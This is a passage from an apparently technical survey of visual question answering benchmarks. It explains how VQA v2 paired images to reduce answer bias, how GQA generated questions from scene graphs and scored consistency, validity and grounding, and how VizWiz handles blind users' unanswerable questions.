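An even split between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 1 bit. A split of 98% to 2%, as for the clock questions, has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so the image can add little information once the question is known. Balancing therefore has to raise the entropy of the answer given the question, not just the entropy of answers across the whole dataset.

Pairing does this directly, because the question alone cannot tell a system which of the two answers belongs to which image.

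### How workers found the second image

Zhang and colleagues had already paired clip-art scenes for yes/no questions. They asked online workers to change each scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers could not flip the answer for about 6% of the test scenes, for example because the clip-art library had no rain. On the finished pairs, a system using only the question did no better than chance.

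Workers could not edit photographs like this in 2017, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a suitable second photograph among those already in COCO:

1. An image-recognition network, VGGNet, turned every photograph into a list of numbers. For each original photograph, a program found the 24 others whose numbers were closest.
2. An online worker saw the question, its original answer and the 24 photographs. The worker picked one for which the question made sense but the original answer was wrong.
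3. Ten other workers answered the question for the chosen photograph. Their most common answer became the new answer.

A question makes sense for a photograph only if its premise is true of that photograph. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if a woman is visible. Workers had to pass a test on this rule before taking part.

Goyal and colleagues found about 195,000 partner images for the training questions, 93,000 for validation and 191,000 for testing. They also added about 18,000 test items to help detect anomalous results. Including the original items, the dataset had more than 443,000 items for training, 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing, although the public release has slightly fewer test items.

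### Questions without a working pair

Workers chose "not possible" for about 135,000 questions, or 22% of the originals. Often the object the question asked about was so small that the similar photographs did not contain it. In other cases, too few photographs would give a different answer. A worker would probably not find a banana that wasn't yellow among 24 photographs, and COCO may not have any picture for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes".

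These questions stayed in the dataset with one image each. They make up only about 12% of all items, because every successful pairing adds an item, but some of them are among the easiest to guess. For example, the method could not balance questions about the colour of bananas, because bananas in photographs are almost always yellow.

Some pairs also failed after a worker had chosen an image. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer among the ten new ones was the same as among the original ten, because people disagreed or the worker had made a mistake. Descriptions of VQA v2 often omit these exceptions. Teney and colleagues wrote in 2017 that every question has two images, whereas the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) more accurately limits the claim to "many questions".

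### The 2017 experiment

To find out how much existing systems had relied on guessing, Goyal and colleagues trained them on the old data and tested them on both the old and the new validation sets. They then retrained the systems on the new data, first on about as many items as the old training set had and then on all of them. These are the scores in percent:

| Training data | Test data | Always "yes" | Question-only baseline | 2015 network with image | HieCoAtt | MCB |
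|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 27.38 | 48.21 | 54.40 | 57.09 | 60.36 |
| Old | New | 24.04 | 41.40 | 47.56 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| New, same size as old | New | 24.04 | 41.47 | 49.23 | 51.88 | 56.08 |
| New, all | New | 24.04 | 43.01 | 51.62 | 54.57 | 59.14 |

HieCoAtt and MCB were two of the stronger systems of 2016, and MCB won that year's VQA Challenge. All these systems are now far out of date, but the experiment is still the main evidence that pairing worked.

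Every trained system scored between six and seven points lower on the new test. More than half of the new validation set consists of the old questions, so the drop on the added questions was larger. VQA's release notes list 121,512 validation questions for the first version and 214,354 for the second. If MCB scored 60.36% on the old questions, it must have scored about 46% on the 92,842 added ones to average 54.22%. The same calculation puts the question-only baseline at about 32% on the added questions, down from 48% on the old ones.

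Goyal and colleagues conclude that the systems had learned to exploit language priors. This is certain for the question-only baseline, since it never receives an image and harder images therefore cannot lower its accuracy. MCB may also have had difficulty distinguishing the added photographs from the originals, because an image-recognition network assigns similar numbers to both, and systems of that time received images as numbers of a similar kind.

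The results by question type at least partly support the first explanation. MCB's score on yes/no questions, where guessing had worked best, fell from 81.2% to 70.4%. Its scores on number questions and on all other questions each fell by only about three points.

Retraining brought MCB back up to 59.14%, but more of this recovery came from extra data than from balance. Balanced data raised the score by 1.9 points with the training set kept at its old size, and using all the new data, roughly twice as much, added another 3.1 points. The baseline gained almost nothing from balanced data of the old size. MCB's lead over it grew from 12 points in the original setting to 16 after full retraining, so the image was contributing more to the score.

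### Scoring both images together

Pairs allow a stricter test, in which a system earns a point only if it answers correctly for both images. Zhang and colleagues introduced this rule for their clip-art pairs. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) notes that guessing from the question alone scores about 50% on those pairs under the usual rule but 0% under the stricter one.

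After training on the old data, HieCoAtt answered only 13.5% of the VQA v2 pairs correctly. In 59.9% of the pairs, it gave the same answer to both images, although people had given different answers. After training on the new data, it answered 17.7% of the pairs correctly and gave the same answer to both images in 49.4%.

Systems improved quickly. In a later journal version of their paper, Goyal and colleagues report that the top teams in the 2017 VQA Challenge got about half of the pairs right. Teney and colleagues, who won that challenge, report that one version of their single network scored 63.2% on the validation split under the usual rule, but earned full marks on both images for only 34.5% of the pairs.

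The official VQA v2 score, which leaderboards report, is based on each item separately instead of the stricter rule. A system that always gives the more predictable of the two answers can therefore still earn about half the credit on a pair. Anyone can use VQA's published list of pairs to calculate the stricter score on the validation split.

Pairing made the ordinary score better at separating systems on yes/no questions. In the 2016 challenge, which used the old data, the top four teams were within 0.15 points of one another on these questions. In 2017, with VQA v2, the spread among the top four was 3.47 points. It also widened on number questions, from 1.51 to 3.19 points, but shrank on all other questions, from 7.03 to 0.75 points. Different teams took part in the two years, so the change of data cannot account for all of these differences.

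### What a pair tests

Most VQA v2 questions are about something visible in a photograph: an object, one of its attributes, a count or an activity. Some of the pairs that Goyal and colleagues print show what can change between two similar pictures:

- "Who is wearing glasses?" has the answers "man" and "woman".
- "Is the umbrella upside down?" has the answers "yes" and "no".
- "How many children are in the bed?" has the answers "1" and "2".

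A system that only recognises the general scene, such as a bedroom with children in it, can get both answers to the last question right only by luck. But few questions need a long chain of reasoning. *From Pixels to Prompts* calls the typical VQA v2 question "single-hop", meaning it takes one step to answer.

The 2017 results also give some idea of which questions were hard. For 85.3% of the test questions, at least one of the top ten teams gave a correct answer. Half of the remaining questions had answers outside the 1,000 most common ones, and most of these required reading text in the image. Others required fine distinctions, such as identifying a particular kind of object, or began with "why". Many of the hard questions that had common answers involved counting.

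Paired photographs usually differ in more than what the question asks about. Suppose the question is where the child is sitting, and one picture shows a fridge and the other shows somebody's arms. A system could answer both correctly by naming the most prominent thing in each picture, without working out where the child is. This was harder with the clip-art pairs, because the two scenes typically differed by only one or two objects.

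Newer benchmarks extend this idea. *NaturalBench* (2024) combines two images with two questions, and the right answer changes with both the image and the question, so a system that ignores either one fails. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) uses 800 pairs from maths and other exam-style benchmarks. In each pair, the second image is a copy of the first with the same layout and style, edited to change a detail the answer depends on. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with clip art.

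### What stayed skewed

Answers became less predictable. "Baseball" slightly overtook "tennis" as an answer to questions beginning "what sport", and "frisbee", "skiing" and "surfing" became more common. Goyal and colleagues grouped questions by their first few words and calculated the entropy of the answers in each group. The average, weighted by group size, rose by 56%. Yet the question-only baseline's score fell only from 48.2% to 43.0% once it had trained on the new data.

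It did best on yes/no questions, scoring 67.0% on the test-standard split, compared with 31.6% on number questions and 27.4% on the rest. Always answering "yes" scored 61.2% on yes/no questions. If every yes/no question were paired with two images that gave opposite answers, that score would be close to 50%, with a little extra from partial credit where people disagreed.

Hudson and Manning made two objections when they introduced GQA. The first is that pairing does not cover 29% of the questions, so some bias remains even in yes/no questions. They don't derive this figure, but it equals the 22% of questions without a partner image plus 9% of the remaining 78%.

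Their second objection is that open questions, those with more than two possible answers, remain "largely unbalanced". A working pair for a yes/no question has one "yes" and one "no", an even split. But if the first answer to an open question is "purple", the worker only has to find a photograph with a different answer, which will often be a common colour like white or red. Pairing can therefore make a common answer even more common. GQA's makers also controlled the answers to open questions, which was possible because a program wrote the questions.

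Goyal and colleagues concede in the journal version that balancing questions one at a time can leave some answers too common for a whole type of question. They tested whether the 2017 challenge entries still depended on such answers. Scores fell by 4 to 6 points when they removed the test questions whose answer was the most common one for that question type, and by 14 to 16 points in total when they also removed those with the second most common answer.

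They take this as evidence that priors still drove every entry, but the larger drop is weak evidence. The two most common answers to a question beginning "is the" are "yes" and "no", so the second filter removes nearly all the yes/no questions, which were the easiest for these systems even with the image.

Priors still seem to cause some errors in generative models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorted the wrong answers of two small models on VQA v2 by type. It attributed 20.4% of the errors from a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prior bias, compared with 4.2% for SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model that scored 7.8 points lower overall. The stronger model may have relied more on what is usually true, but making fewer errors of other kinds would also raise its percentage.

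## GQA: generated questions, one correct answer and measures beyond accuracy

Balancing VQA v2 meant finding photographs that would offset the habits of the people who wrote its questions. GQA's questions came from a program, which generated far more than the benchmark needed. Hudson and Manning discarded most of them to control how often each answer occurs. The program also recorded the steps behind every answer, so GQA can measure more than accuracy.

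### From a scene graph to a question

One of Hudson and Manning's examples, "What color is the apple on the white table?", is generated from a small part of a scene graph. The graph has entries for the apple and the table, each with a position in the photograph and usually one to three attributes, such as "white" for the table. The relation "on" connects the apple to the table.

Four operations lead to the answer:

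1. *Select: table* finds the table in the graph.
2. *Filter: white* keeps it only if it is white.
3. *Relate (subject, on): apple* follows the relation "on" to the apple. "Subject" means that the apple is the thing on top, not the thing underneath.
4. *Query: color* looks up the apple's colour.

If the graph lists the apple as red, the reference answer is "red". Nobody looks at the photograph again to check.

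The wording comes from a pattern with gaps for the kind of property and the object. This pattern starts with "what" or "which" and has an optional "do you think", so the same four operations could also be worded as "Which color do you think is the apple on the white table?" Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of the 524 patterns by hand and made the other 274 by replacing specific words with gaps in questions from the 2015 VQA dataset.

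The gap for the object can hold a long phrase. If an object detector confirms that the photograph has only one apple, the program can use a direct reference, "the apple". An indirect reference picks out an object by its attributes or its relations to other objects, as in "the apple on the white table". These phrases can nest, as in a question that asks who is looking at "the animal that is wearing the red coat in front ...". The final operation is often simple, such as naming an object, and most of the difficulty lies in finding the right object.

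In the published version of their paper, Hudson and Manning report that 6% of the questions take one step, 42% take two, 44% take three and 8% take four or more. The apple question is therefore among those with the most steps.

The scene graphs come from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described the contents of photographs in their own words, and they needed a lot of cleaning before they could be used. Hudson and Manning fixed typing errors, merged synonyms and dropped rare terms, which left 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They removed relations that would sound odd in a question, such as a hand "hugging" a bear, and added whether one object is to the left or right of another. For the test set, they collected about 5,000 new scene graphs and kept them hidden.

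### Questions about things that are not there

GQA's program is designed to generate some questions about decoys, which are things absent from the photograph, whereas the people who wrote the 2015 VQA questions rarely asked about absent things.

If a girl in the photograph is eating a cake, the program can generate the question "Is the girl eating ice cream?" It picks a decoy, here ice cream, that is likely to occur with "eating" and alongside the other objects in the scene. Without this rule, it might generate a question about whether the girl is eating a bicycle, which a system could answer without the image. For each concept, Hudson and Manning also listed others that are too similar to serve as decoys, so the program won't generate a question about whether a pink object is orange.

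A decoy object has to be absent from the photograph, not just from the scene graph. Hudson and Manning acknowledge that Visual Genome cannot list everything in every picture, so they also ran object detectors with a low threshold, making even an uncertain detection count against treating an object as absent. This makes mistakes less likely, but if both the graph and the detectors miss a fence, the reference answer to "Is there a fence?" will wrongly be "no".

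### How smoothing makes answers harder to guess

Most apples in photographs are red, so a system could answer "red" to every question about an apple's colour and often be right. To make such guesses less useful, Hudson and Manning put each question into two groups. The global group contains all questions with the same type of answer, such as colour. The local group is limited to questions about the same object as well, such as the colour of apples. They then evened out the distribution of answers, first within the global groups and then within the local ones.

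Both levels matter. If the colours were even only overall, "yellow" could still be a safe guess for bananas.

Within a group, the procedure orders the answers from most to least common. Let c₁ be the share of the most common answer, c₂ the share of the next, and so on. For each position i in the list, the program discards questions until

(c₁ + … + cᵢ) / (1 − (c₁ + … + cᵢ)) ≤ b

where b is a limit that the makers choose. The fraction compares the top i answers with all the rest.

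If the program has generated 1,000 questions about the colour of apples and 800 have the answer "red", the ratio of "red" to all other answers is 4. If b is 2, the program discards 400 of the "red" questions, which leaves 400 against 200. It then compares the two most common answers with the rest and continues down the list. Further limits on the ratio between neighbouring answers keep the answers in their original order of frequency, so "red" remains the most common answer but by a smaller margin.

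This procedure can drop most of the questions about yellow bananas, as long as the scene graphs contain a few bananas of other colours. Unlike VQA v2's pairing method, it doesn't need a green banana for every yellow one.

Smoothing raised the entropy of the answers by 72%. Goyal and colleagues reported a rise of 56% for VQA v2, but they grouped questions by their first words and started from different data, so the figures aren't comparable. Hudson and Manning then adjusted the mix of question types and removed questions that were too similar to others. Together, these steps reduced 22.7 million questions to a balanced set of 1.7 million.

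Some guessing still works because GQA keeps part of the real-world pattern of answers by design. A baseline that always gives the most common answer in a question's local group scores 31.31%.

### One reference and one point

GQA's accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the single reference. According to Stanford's GQA evaluation page, only the balanced test questions count, even if a developer trained the system on the full set of 22.7 million questions.

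Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a couch, the question is what the cat is lying on, and a system answers "sofa". Under VQA accuracy, "sofa" scores 90% if six of the ten people who answered the question wrote "couch", three wrote "sofa" and one wrote "bed". Under GQA, it scores zero if the reference answer is "couch". The advantage of a single reference is that a careless answer such as "bed" also gets no credit.

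The scoring program does not normalise answers. *eval gqa*, a copy of the official script adapted for the generative model LLaVA, only checks whether the model's answer and the correct answer are identical strings. "Couch" would therefore be marked wrong if the correct answer is "couch", unless the developer converted it to lower case first.

Merging synonyms in the scene graphs probably reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Nooralahzadeh and Sennrich (2022), in *Improving the Cross-Lingual Generalisation in Visual Question Answering*, point out that GQA accepts only one label where "couch" and "sofa", or "lady" and "woman", are both plausible. They tested two models on xGQA, a version of GQA with questions in seven more languages. When they also accepted synonyms and singular or plural forms of the reference answer, average scores rose by 0.9 to 1.85 points for one model and by 3.42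 to 4.56 for the other, depending on the training method. Both models are now old, but the difference in their gains suggests that exact match may also distort comparisons between models.

*From Training-Free to Adaptive* (2024) avoids the problem by keeping only 5,677 questions that ask for "yes" or "no" or offer a choice of answers, about half of the evaluation set. This leaves out the open questions, which were much harder for 2019 systems.

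### Consistency

A system that has just called an apple red should not call it green in answer to the next question. Because every GQA question has a program, Hudson and Manning could work out which questions entail others, meaning that the answer to one settles the answer to another. Their consistency measure uses these links:

1. Take the set Q of all questions that the system answered correctly.
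2. For each question q in Q, find the questions it entails.
3. Calculate s(q), the share of those entailed questions that the system also answered correctly.
4. Average s(q) over all the questions in Q.

For example, suppose a system correctly answers "yes" to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" These are three of the entailed questions, with invented answers from the system:

| Entailed question | Correct answer | System's answer |
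|---|---|---|
| Is the plate to the right of the apple? | yes | yes |
| Is there a red fruit to the left of the plate? | yes | no |
| What is the white thing to the right of the apple? | plate | plate |

The system gets two out of three, so s(q) is 67%.

The name "consistency" is slightly misleading, because the measure rewards repeatedly correct answers, not just answers that agree with each other. A system that mistakes a red apple for a green one in every question answers consistently but gets no credit for it.

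*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) objects that consistency checks such as GQA's show that answers conflict but not which one is wrong or why. The claim that they don't show which one is wrong seems too strong for GQA, because the starting answer has to match its reference, so the mistake must be in the entailed answer unless a reference is wrong. But the score does not show why the system made the mistake. In the table above, it may have failed to recognise an apple as a fruit, or it may have misread the question.

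### Validity and plausibility

Validity is the share of answers that are of the right kind. For a colour question, any colour is valid, and for a yes/no question, only "yes" and "no" are. If the question asks for the colour of a red apple, "purple" is wrong but valid, while "table" is also invalid.

Plausibility is stricter and requires an answer to occur at least once with the same object anywhere in GQA's scene graphs. "Green" is plausible for an apple because some apples in the data are green, but "purple" is not. The same test applies to relations, so "pizza" is an implausible answer to what an elephant is eating unless some scene graph contains an elephant eating pizza.

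The test can fail for uncommon objects because the data contain too few examples, as Hudson and Manning acknowledge. A single labelling error can instead make an absurd answer count as plausible throughout the dataset.

Neither measure depends on what is in the particular photograph. A system can score highly on both by learning language priors, such as which answers usually go with which questions.

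### Distribution and grounding

The distribution measure compares how often a system gives each answer with how often that answer is correct. For each group of questions, it calculates the chi-square statistic:

χ² = sum of (o − e)² / e over all correct answers in the group

where e is the number of times an answer is correct and o is the number of times the system gave it. The script averages the results, gives larger groups more weight, and divides by 100. Lower scores are better.

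Suppose "red" is correct for 50 questions in a group, "green" for 30 and "yellow" for 20. A system that overuses the most common answer might say "red" 80 times, "green" 15 times and "yellow" 5 times. Its χ² is 30²/50 + 15²/30 + 15²/20 = 36.75, and dividing by 100 gives 0.37. A system that gives the three answers 50, 30 and 20 times scores a perfect 0, even if every answer is wrong. The measure can detect a system that ignores rare answers, but it can't show whether a system uses them correctly.

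Published descriptions differ on what counts as a group. Stanford's page gives questions about the colour of apples as an example, but the code in *eval gqa* uses the broader global groups, such as all colour questions.

Grounding applies only to systems with an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each part of the image. GQA stores the position of every object mentioned in a question or its full-sentence answer, and the grounding score adds up the attention on those regions. If a system is asked the color of the apple on the table and puts most of its attention on a window, its grounding is poor even if it correctly answers "red".

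The score also depends on how the system divides up the image. Systems given a list of detected objects scored about 80%, compared with 43% for those given a grid of image squares. Hudson and Manning conclude that object lists let a system focus more precisely. That may be true, but the scoring also puts grids at a disadvantage. In *eval gqa*, the default grid is 7 by 7, and attention on a square counts only in proportion to how much of the square the object covers. If a small apple fills a fifth of its square, a system that puts all its attention there gets only a fifth of the credit.

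### The results from 2019

Hudson and Manning tested simple baselines and two stronger systems. BottomUp was their own reimplementation of the system that won the 2017 VQA Challenge. MAC is a network that answers in several steps, directing its attention to different parts of the question and image at each one. A few months later, *Learning by Abstraction* (2019) introduced the Neural State Machine, which builds its own scene graph from the image and moves through it step by step. The results, in percent except for the distribution score, were:

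| | Question-only | Image-only | BottomUp | MAC | Neural State Machine | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.07 | 17.82 | 49.74 | 54.06 | 63.17 | 89.3 |
| Consistency | 68.68 | 62.40 | 78.71 | 81.59 | 93.25 | 98.4 |
| Validity | 96.39 | 35.78 | 96.18 | 96.16 | 96.41 | 98.9 |
| Plausibility | 87.30 | 34.84 | 84.57 | 84.48 | 84.28 | 97.2 |
| Distribution (lower is better) | 17.93 | 19.99 | 5.98 | 5.34 | 3.71 | – |
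| Grounding | – | – | 78.47 | 82.24 | – | – |

The human figures are for the majority answer of five people. The GQA paper's abstract gives 42.1% for the question-only baseline, while its table gives 41.07%.

All of these networks are long out of date, but their results are still useful for judging the measures.

Validity and plausibility scores barely differed between systems. The baseline that received only the question scored higher than MAC on both. The Neural State Machine's accuracy was nine points higher than MAC's, but its validity was only a quarter of a point higher and its plausibility was slightly lower.

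Consistency was more informative, but systems approached the human level on it much sooner than on accuracy. The Neural State Machine was five points behind people on consistency and 26 points behind on accuracy. A system can score high on consistency by being reliable on the questions it can answer, because the measure only tests it on questions whose answers follow from those it has already answered correctly.

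The image-only baseline scored 62.40% on consistency despite answering fewer than one question in five correctly, which shows how odd this score can be for a weak system. The baseline probably answered "yes" or "no" to every question, because its validity of 35.78% is close to the share of questions that take such an answer. If so, it was right only on yes-or-no questions.

### What the question types reveal

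Each question's program also determines its type, so developers can see where a system gains and loses points:

| Type | Example | Share of questions | Question-only | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | What color is the apple? | 53% | 22.69% | 38.91% | 87.4% |
| Verify | Is the apple red? | 22% | 65.78% | 75.45% | 90.1% |
| Choose | Is the apple green or red? | 12% | 57.15% | 70.59% | 94.3% |
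| Logical | Is the apple red and shiny? | 10% | 61.73% | 69.99% | 88.5% |
| Compare | Who is taller, the boy or the girl? | 3% | 57.79% | 60.04% | 93.1% |

On comparison questions, MAC scored only about two points higher than a network that was not given the image. This weakness barely affects the overall score because few of the questions are comparisons. On open questions, MAC scored 16 points higher than that network but 48 points lower than people.

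Hudson and Manning also measured how much of the difficulty came from the wording by giving MAC each question's program instead of its English text. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 59.7%, and its consistency from 81.59% to 85.85%. Interpreting the English therefore lowered MAC's accuracy by about six points, far less than the gap between MAC and human performance. Accuracy fell as the number of reasoning steps grew, but it rose with the number of words. Hudson and Manning suggest that longer questions contain more clues that a system can use to avoid reasoning about the image.

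The stored programs and object links also allow tests of new combinations. *Learning by Abstraction* removed every question about food or animals from the training data and tested systems only on such questions. MAC scored 31.12% and the Neural State Machine 40.24%. In another test, systems trained on wordings like "What is the X covered by?" had to answer "What is covering the X?" MAC scored 47.27% and the Neural State Machine 55.72%. Either test would be much harder to set up with VQA v2, because its questions have no record of their structure.

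### What generated questions lose

*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* credits GQA with avoiding many human biases because people did not write its questions. GQA does avoid the human habit of asking only about visible things. But people wrote the scene graphs, choosing which objects to list and what to call them. The question-only baseline also scores 41.07%, which shows that many regularities remain.

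GQA's questions are clearly less natural than those in VQA v2. Hudson and Manning show questions from both datasets for the same photographs. For one, a person wrote, "Does this man need a haircut?" and GQA's program generated, "Who is in front of the appliance on the left?" Stanford's *The GQA Dataset* describes the generated questions as "grammatical, diverse and idiomatic", but one of the paper's examples is "Is the giraffe is behind the man?" The survey *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) finds that GQA's language is not diverse enough and that ambiguous questions are fairly common.

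Hudson and Manning use their cross-benchmark test to argue that the questions are realistic. After training only on GQA, MAC did about as well on VQA as a simpler network trained on VQA. This suggests that skills learned from GQA help with questions people write. However, further training on VQA raised MAC's score only to 60.5%, about eight points below its score when it trained on VQA from the start.

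GQA has no "why" questions and none that require reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it. More than half of its questions are about relations between objects, compared with about a fifth in VQA v2, so a GQA score mostly reflects a narrower set of skills than a VQA v2 score.

Dependence on scene graphs is probably the more serious problem for scoring. *FACTUAL* (2023) examined 100 Visual Genome scene graphs and reports missing facts and mistakes, such as a relation recorded as "rest balls on ten". Those graphs had not gone through GQA's cleaning, so the error rate in GQA should be lower. But cleaning can remove a nonsensical relation more easily than it can add an object that nobody listed. GQA also has only one reference answer per question, so no other answers can outvote a wrong one.

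When Hudson and Manning grouped the questions by what they ask about, people scored lowest, at 88.1%, on whether an object exists, the group on which MAC scored highest. This may be because the scene graphs are incomplete, so a person who correctly sees an unlisted object is marked wrong. In *CHIRP*, Roger, Humane and colleagues (2025) found 9 wrong reference answers in a sample of 100 GQA questions, so such errors may account for much of the gap between the human score of 89.3% and 100%.

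### The extra measures in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys still present the extra measures as one of GQA's strengths. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes them as a diagnostic profile of a system's reasoning rather than a pass/fail grade, and *From Pixels to Prompts* lists consistency, validity and plausibility alongside accuracy. But papers from 2025 and 2026 usually report only accuracy, and new results on the other measures are hard to find. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses GQA to test confidence estimates from models such as LLaVA and Gemma, but it applies its own measures.

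There are practical reasons for this. Measuring consistency requires answers to the entailed questions, many of which are outside the balanced set, so on test-dev a developer has to run the model on about 172,000 questions instead of 12,600. Measuring grounding requires a single map of attention over the image, whereas generative models typically have many maps in many layers.

Validity and plausibility are computed from a file that lists the acceptable answers to each question, but the *eval gqa* script can run without this file on test-dev. It then prints a warning that it can't evaluate the two measures, but still reports 0.00% for both. The distribution score requires only the questions and the model's answers, so developers who run the script for accuracy also get this score.

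## VizWiz: blind people's own photographs and questions that may have no answer

The blind people who used the VizWiz app could not check whether their photographs showed what they were asking about, and more than a quarter of their questions could not be answered from the picture. By contrast, the people who wrote VQA v2's questions could see the photographs, and the program that generated GQA's questions had a list of what was in each image.

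### From the app to the dataset

Over four years, 11,045 people used the app to ask 72,205 questions. Gurari and colleagues started from the 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to share them anonymously. Online workers transcribed the recorded questions to keep voices out of the dataset, and the researchers re-saved every image to remove metadata such as location.

They then dropped 7,477 recordings with fewer than two words. Online workers flagged another 4,626 images that showed a face, a name, an address, a bank card or anything else that might identify the photographer. Two of the researchers checked the rest and removed 2,693 more. Some of these showed faces reflected in screens or windows. Another 578 were of such poor quality that the researchers suspected image processing could reveal something private.

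These steps removed 14,796 questions, which should leave 33,373. The published dataset has 31,173, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The filtering was necessary, but it removed many things that blind people need read to them, such as addressed letters, prescriptions and financial statements. These may be the cases where an AI system is most welcome. In *It’s trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI tools to describe images. More than half said they would mostly or always use AI without a human helper when personal privacy mattered most. VizWiz has few such private items, and Gurari and colleagues suggest researchers could create artificial ones.

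### Spoken questions and unseen photographs

The most common question in VizWiz is "What is this?" It gives a system very little information about the answer, whereas a question beginning "How many" narrows the answer to a number.

Because people spoke their questions, many begin with "Hi", "Okay" or "Please". About 28% start with a word that begins fewer than 5% of all questions, compared with 13% in a sample from VQA v2. Some recordings started too late. "Oven set to thanks?" is presumably the end of a question about what the oven is set to. Others ran too long, and one includes the speaker's remark about having trouble stopping the recording.

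A few questions could not be answered from any photograph. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering*, give the example "What will I do tomorrow".

The photographs can be blurred or badly lit, have a finger over the lens, or show an object half outside the frame. For 28% of the images, at least two of the ten people who answered wrote that the image was unsuitable. Text is particularly difficult, because a slight blur can make a box's label unreadable even when the box is still recognisable. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages, of which only 46% were legible.

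### Ten answers and two ways to decline

The app had sent each question to whoever could reply quickly, including paid workers and people on Facebook or Twitter. Gurari and colleagues collected ten new answers per question instead of using those replies. The new answers came from US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks.

The workers knew that blind people had taken the pictures. Instead of giving an answer, they could decline in two ways:

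- "Unsuitable image" was for a picture too poor to answer the question from, such as one that was all white, all black or too blurry.
- "Unanswerable" was for a question that the image did not answer, for example because the object was missing.

The reference answers therefore come from sighted strangers. The people who asked the questions had no say in which answers count as correct.

Gurari and colleagues also cleaned up the answers more thoroughly than the VQA makers had. They corrected spelling and removed filler words such as "is", "and", "with" and "of", so "salt and pepper" would become "salt pepper". The standard VQA scoring script does not remove these words, so under it a system's answer of "salt and pepper" would not match.

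### Why there are two rates of unanswerable questions

Gurari and colleagues give two figures for how often questions have no answer, 28.63% and 34.6%. The first is the share of questions for which at least half of the ten people wrote "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image". The second comes from a breakdown of system scores by type of answer, and they do not say how they assigned the types. They probably followed the VQA practice of using the most common answer.

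If so, the second figure should be higher, because the most common answer can have fewer than five votes. For example, if four people write "unanswerable", three write "soup", two write "tomato soup" and one writes "can", the question's type is "unanswerable", but it does not count towards the 28.63% because six of the ten people gave an answer.

The dataset has changed a little since 2018. Le and colleagues list these sizes for the 2020 version, in which each training and validation question has an official label of answerable or unanswerable:

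| Split | First release | 2020 version | Unanswerable in the 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20,000 | 20,523 | 5,542 (27%) |
| Validation | 3,173 | 4,319 | 1,382 (32%) |
| Test | 8,000 | 8,000 | hidden |

The validation split has a noticeably larger share of unanswerable questions than the training split, so a system that often declines to answer will score somewhat higher on it.

### What "unanswerable" earns

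VQA accuracy has no special rule for declining. The scoring program treats "unanswerable" as a string like any other.

In the first validation item in *VizWiz VQA*, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, the spoken "question" is a remark that the speaker hopes this picture is better than the last one. Eight people answered "unanswerable", one wrote "blank screen" and one wrote "cannot repair this computer automatically". A system that answers "unanswerable" scores 100%, while one that reads out the error message scores 30%, although the message is probably what the person wanted to know.

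In the next item, someone asks what a medicine is. At least three people wrote "night time" and at least two wrote "unanswerable", so a model that answers "unanswerable" scores at least 60%, even though several people could read part of the label.

The wording of a refusal also affects its score. "The image is too blurry to read" scores zero unless somebody wrote exactly that. The two official responses, "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable", do not match each other either. If eight people write "unsuitable image" and two write "unanswerable", a system that replies "unanswerable" gets only 60%, even though all ten people agree that they cannot answer.

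A system that answered "unanswerable" every time would score roughly 30%, or a little more. Gurari and colleagues do not report this score, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Systems trained only on VizWiz scored about 80% on the 34.6% of questions with that answer type. If the constant answer did equally well on them, they would contribute 28 points to the overall score. It would also earn partial credit on other questions where one or two people had declined to answer, as with the medicine. The estimate could be slightly high, because the trained systems could also choose "unsuitable image".

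### The 2018 results by type of answer

A score of 30% for ignoring both the image and the question is about twice what real systems achieved when Gurari and colleagues first tried them on VizWiz. These are the results, in percent, for their version of the design that won the 2017 VQA Challenge:

| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Unanswerable | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 only | 13.4 | 58.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
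| VQA v2, then VizWiz | 47.5 | 66.9 | 22.0 | 77.6 | 29.4 |
| VizWiz only | 46.9 | 59.6 | 21.0 | 80.5 | 27.3 |
| *Share of questions* | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 34.6 | 58.9 |

Further training on VizWiz raised the overall score by 34 points, mainly because the system learned when to decline to answer. When each question type's score is multiplied by its share of the questions, about 25 of those points come from unanswerable questions and about 9 from the "other" type, which includes naming objects and reading labels.

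More than half of the system's overall score of 47.5%, about 27 points, came from unanswerable questions. On questions with ordinary answers, it got less than a third of the available credit. Two systems with the same VizWiz score can therefore differ greatly in how often they help someone, so the score needs to be broken down by answer type.

The starting point was low largely because a list of answers from VQA v2 lacks many that VizWiz requires. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts (2021)* describes the more general problem that a system trained only on answerable questions will always give an answer, because answering was correct in every training example.

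Training on VizWiz did not prepare systems for VQA v2 either. Systems trained only on VizWiz scored between 21.8% and 22.8% on the VQA v2 test, slightly less than the 24% they would have got on the validation split by always answering "yes".

The human score is 75%, and as on VQA v2, a system could score well above that. More than three people agreed on the most popular answer for 72.83% of questions, exactly three for 15.5% and exactly two for 9.67%. A system that always gave the most popular answer would therefore score about 93%.

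Systems improved on VizWiz in the following years, but more slowly than on VQA v2. *What's Different between Visual Question Answering (2022)* compared seven designs from 2017 to 2021 on both datasets, found that the gap between the scores was growing, and concluded that developers may have been fitting their designs to the more popular benchmark.

### Predicting whether a question has an answer

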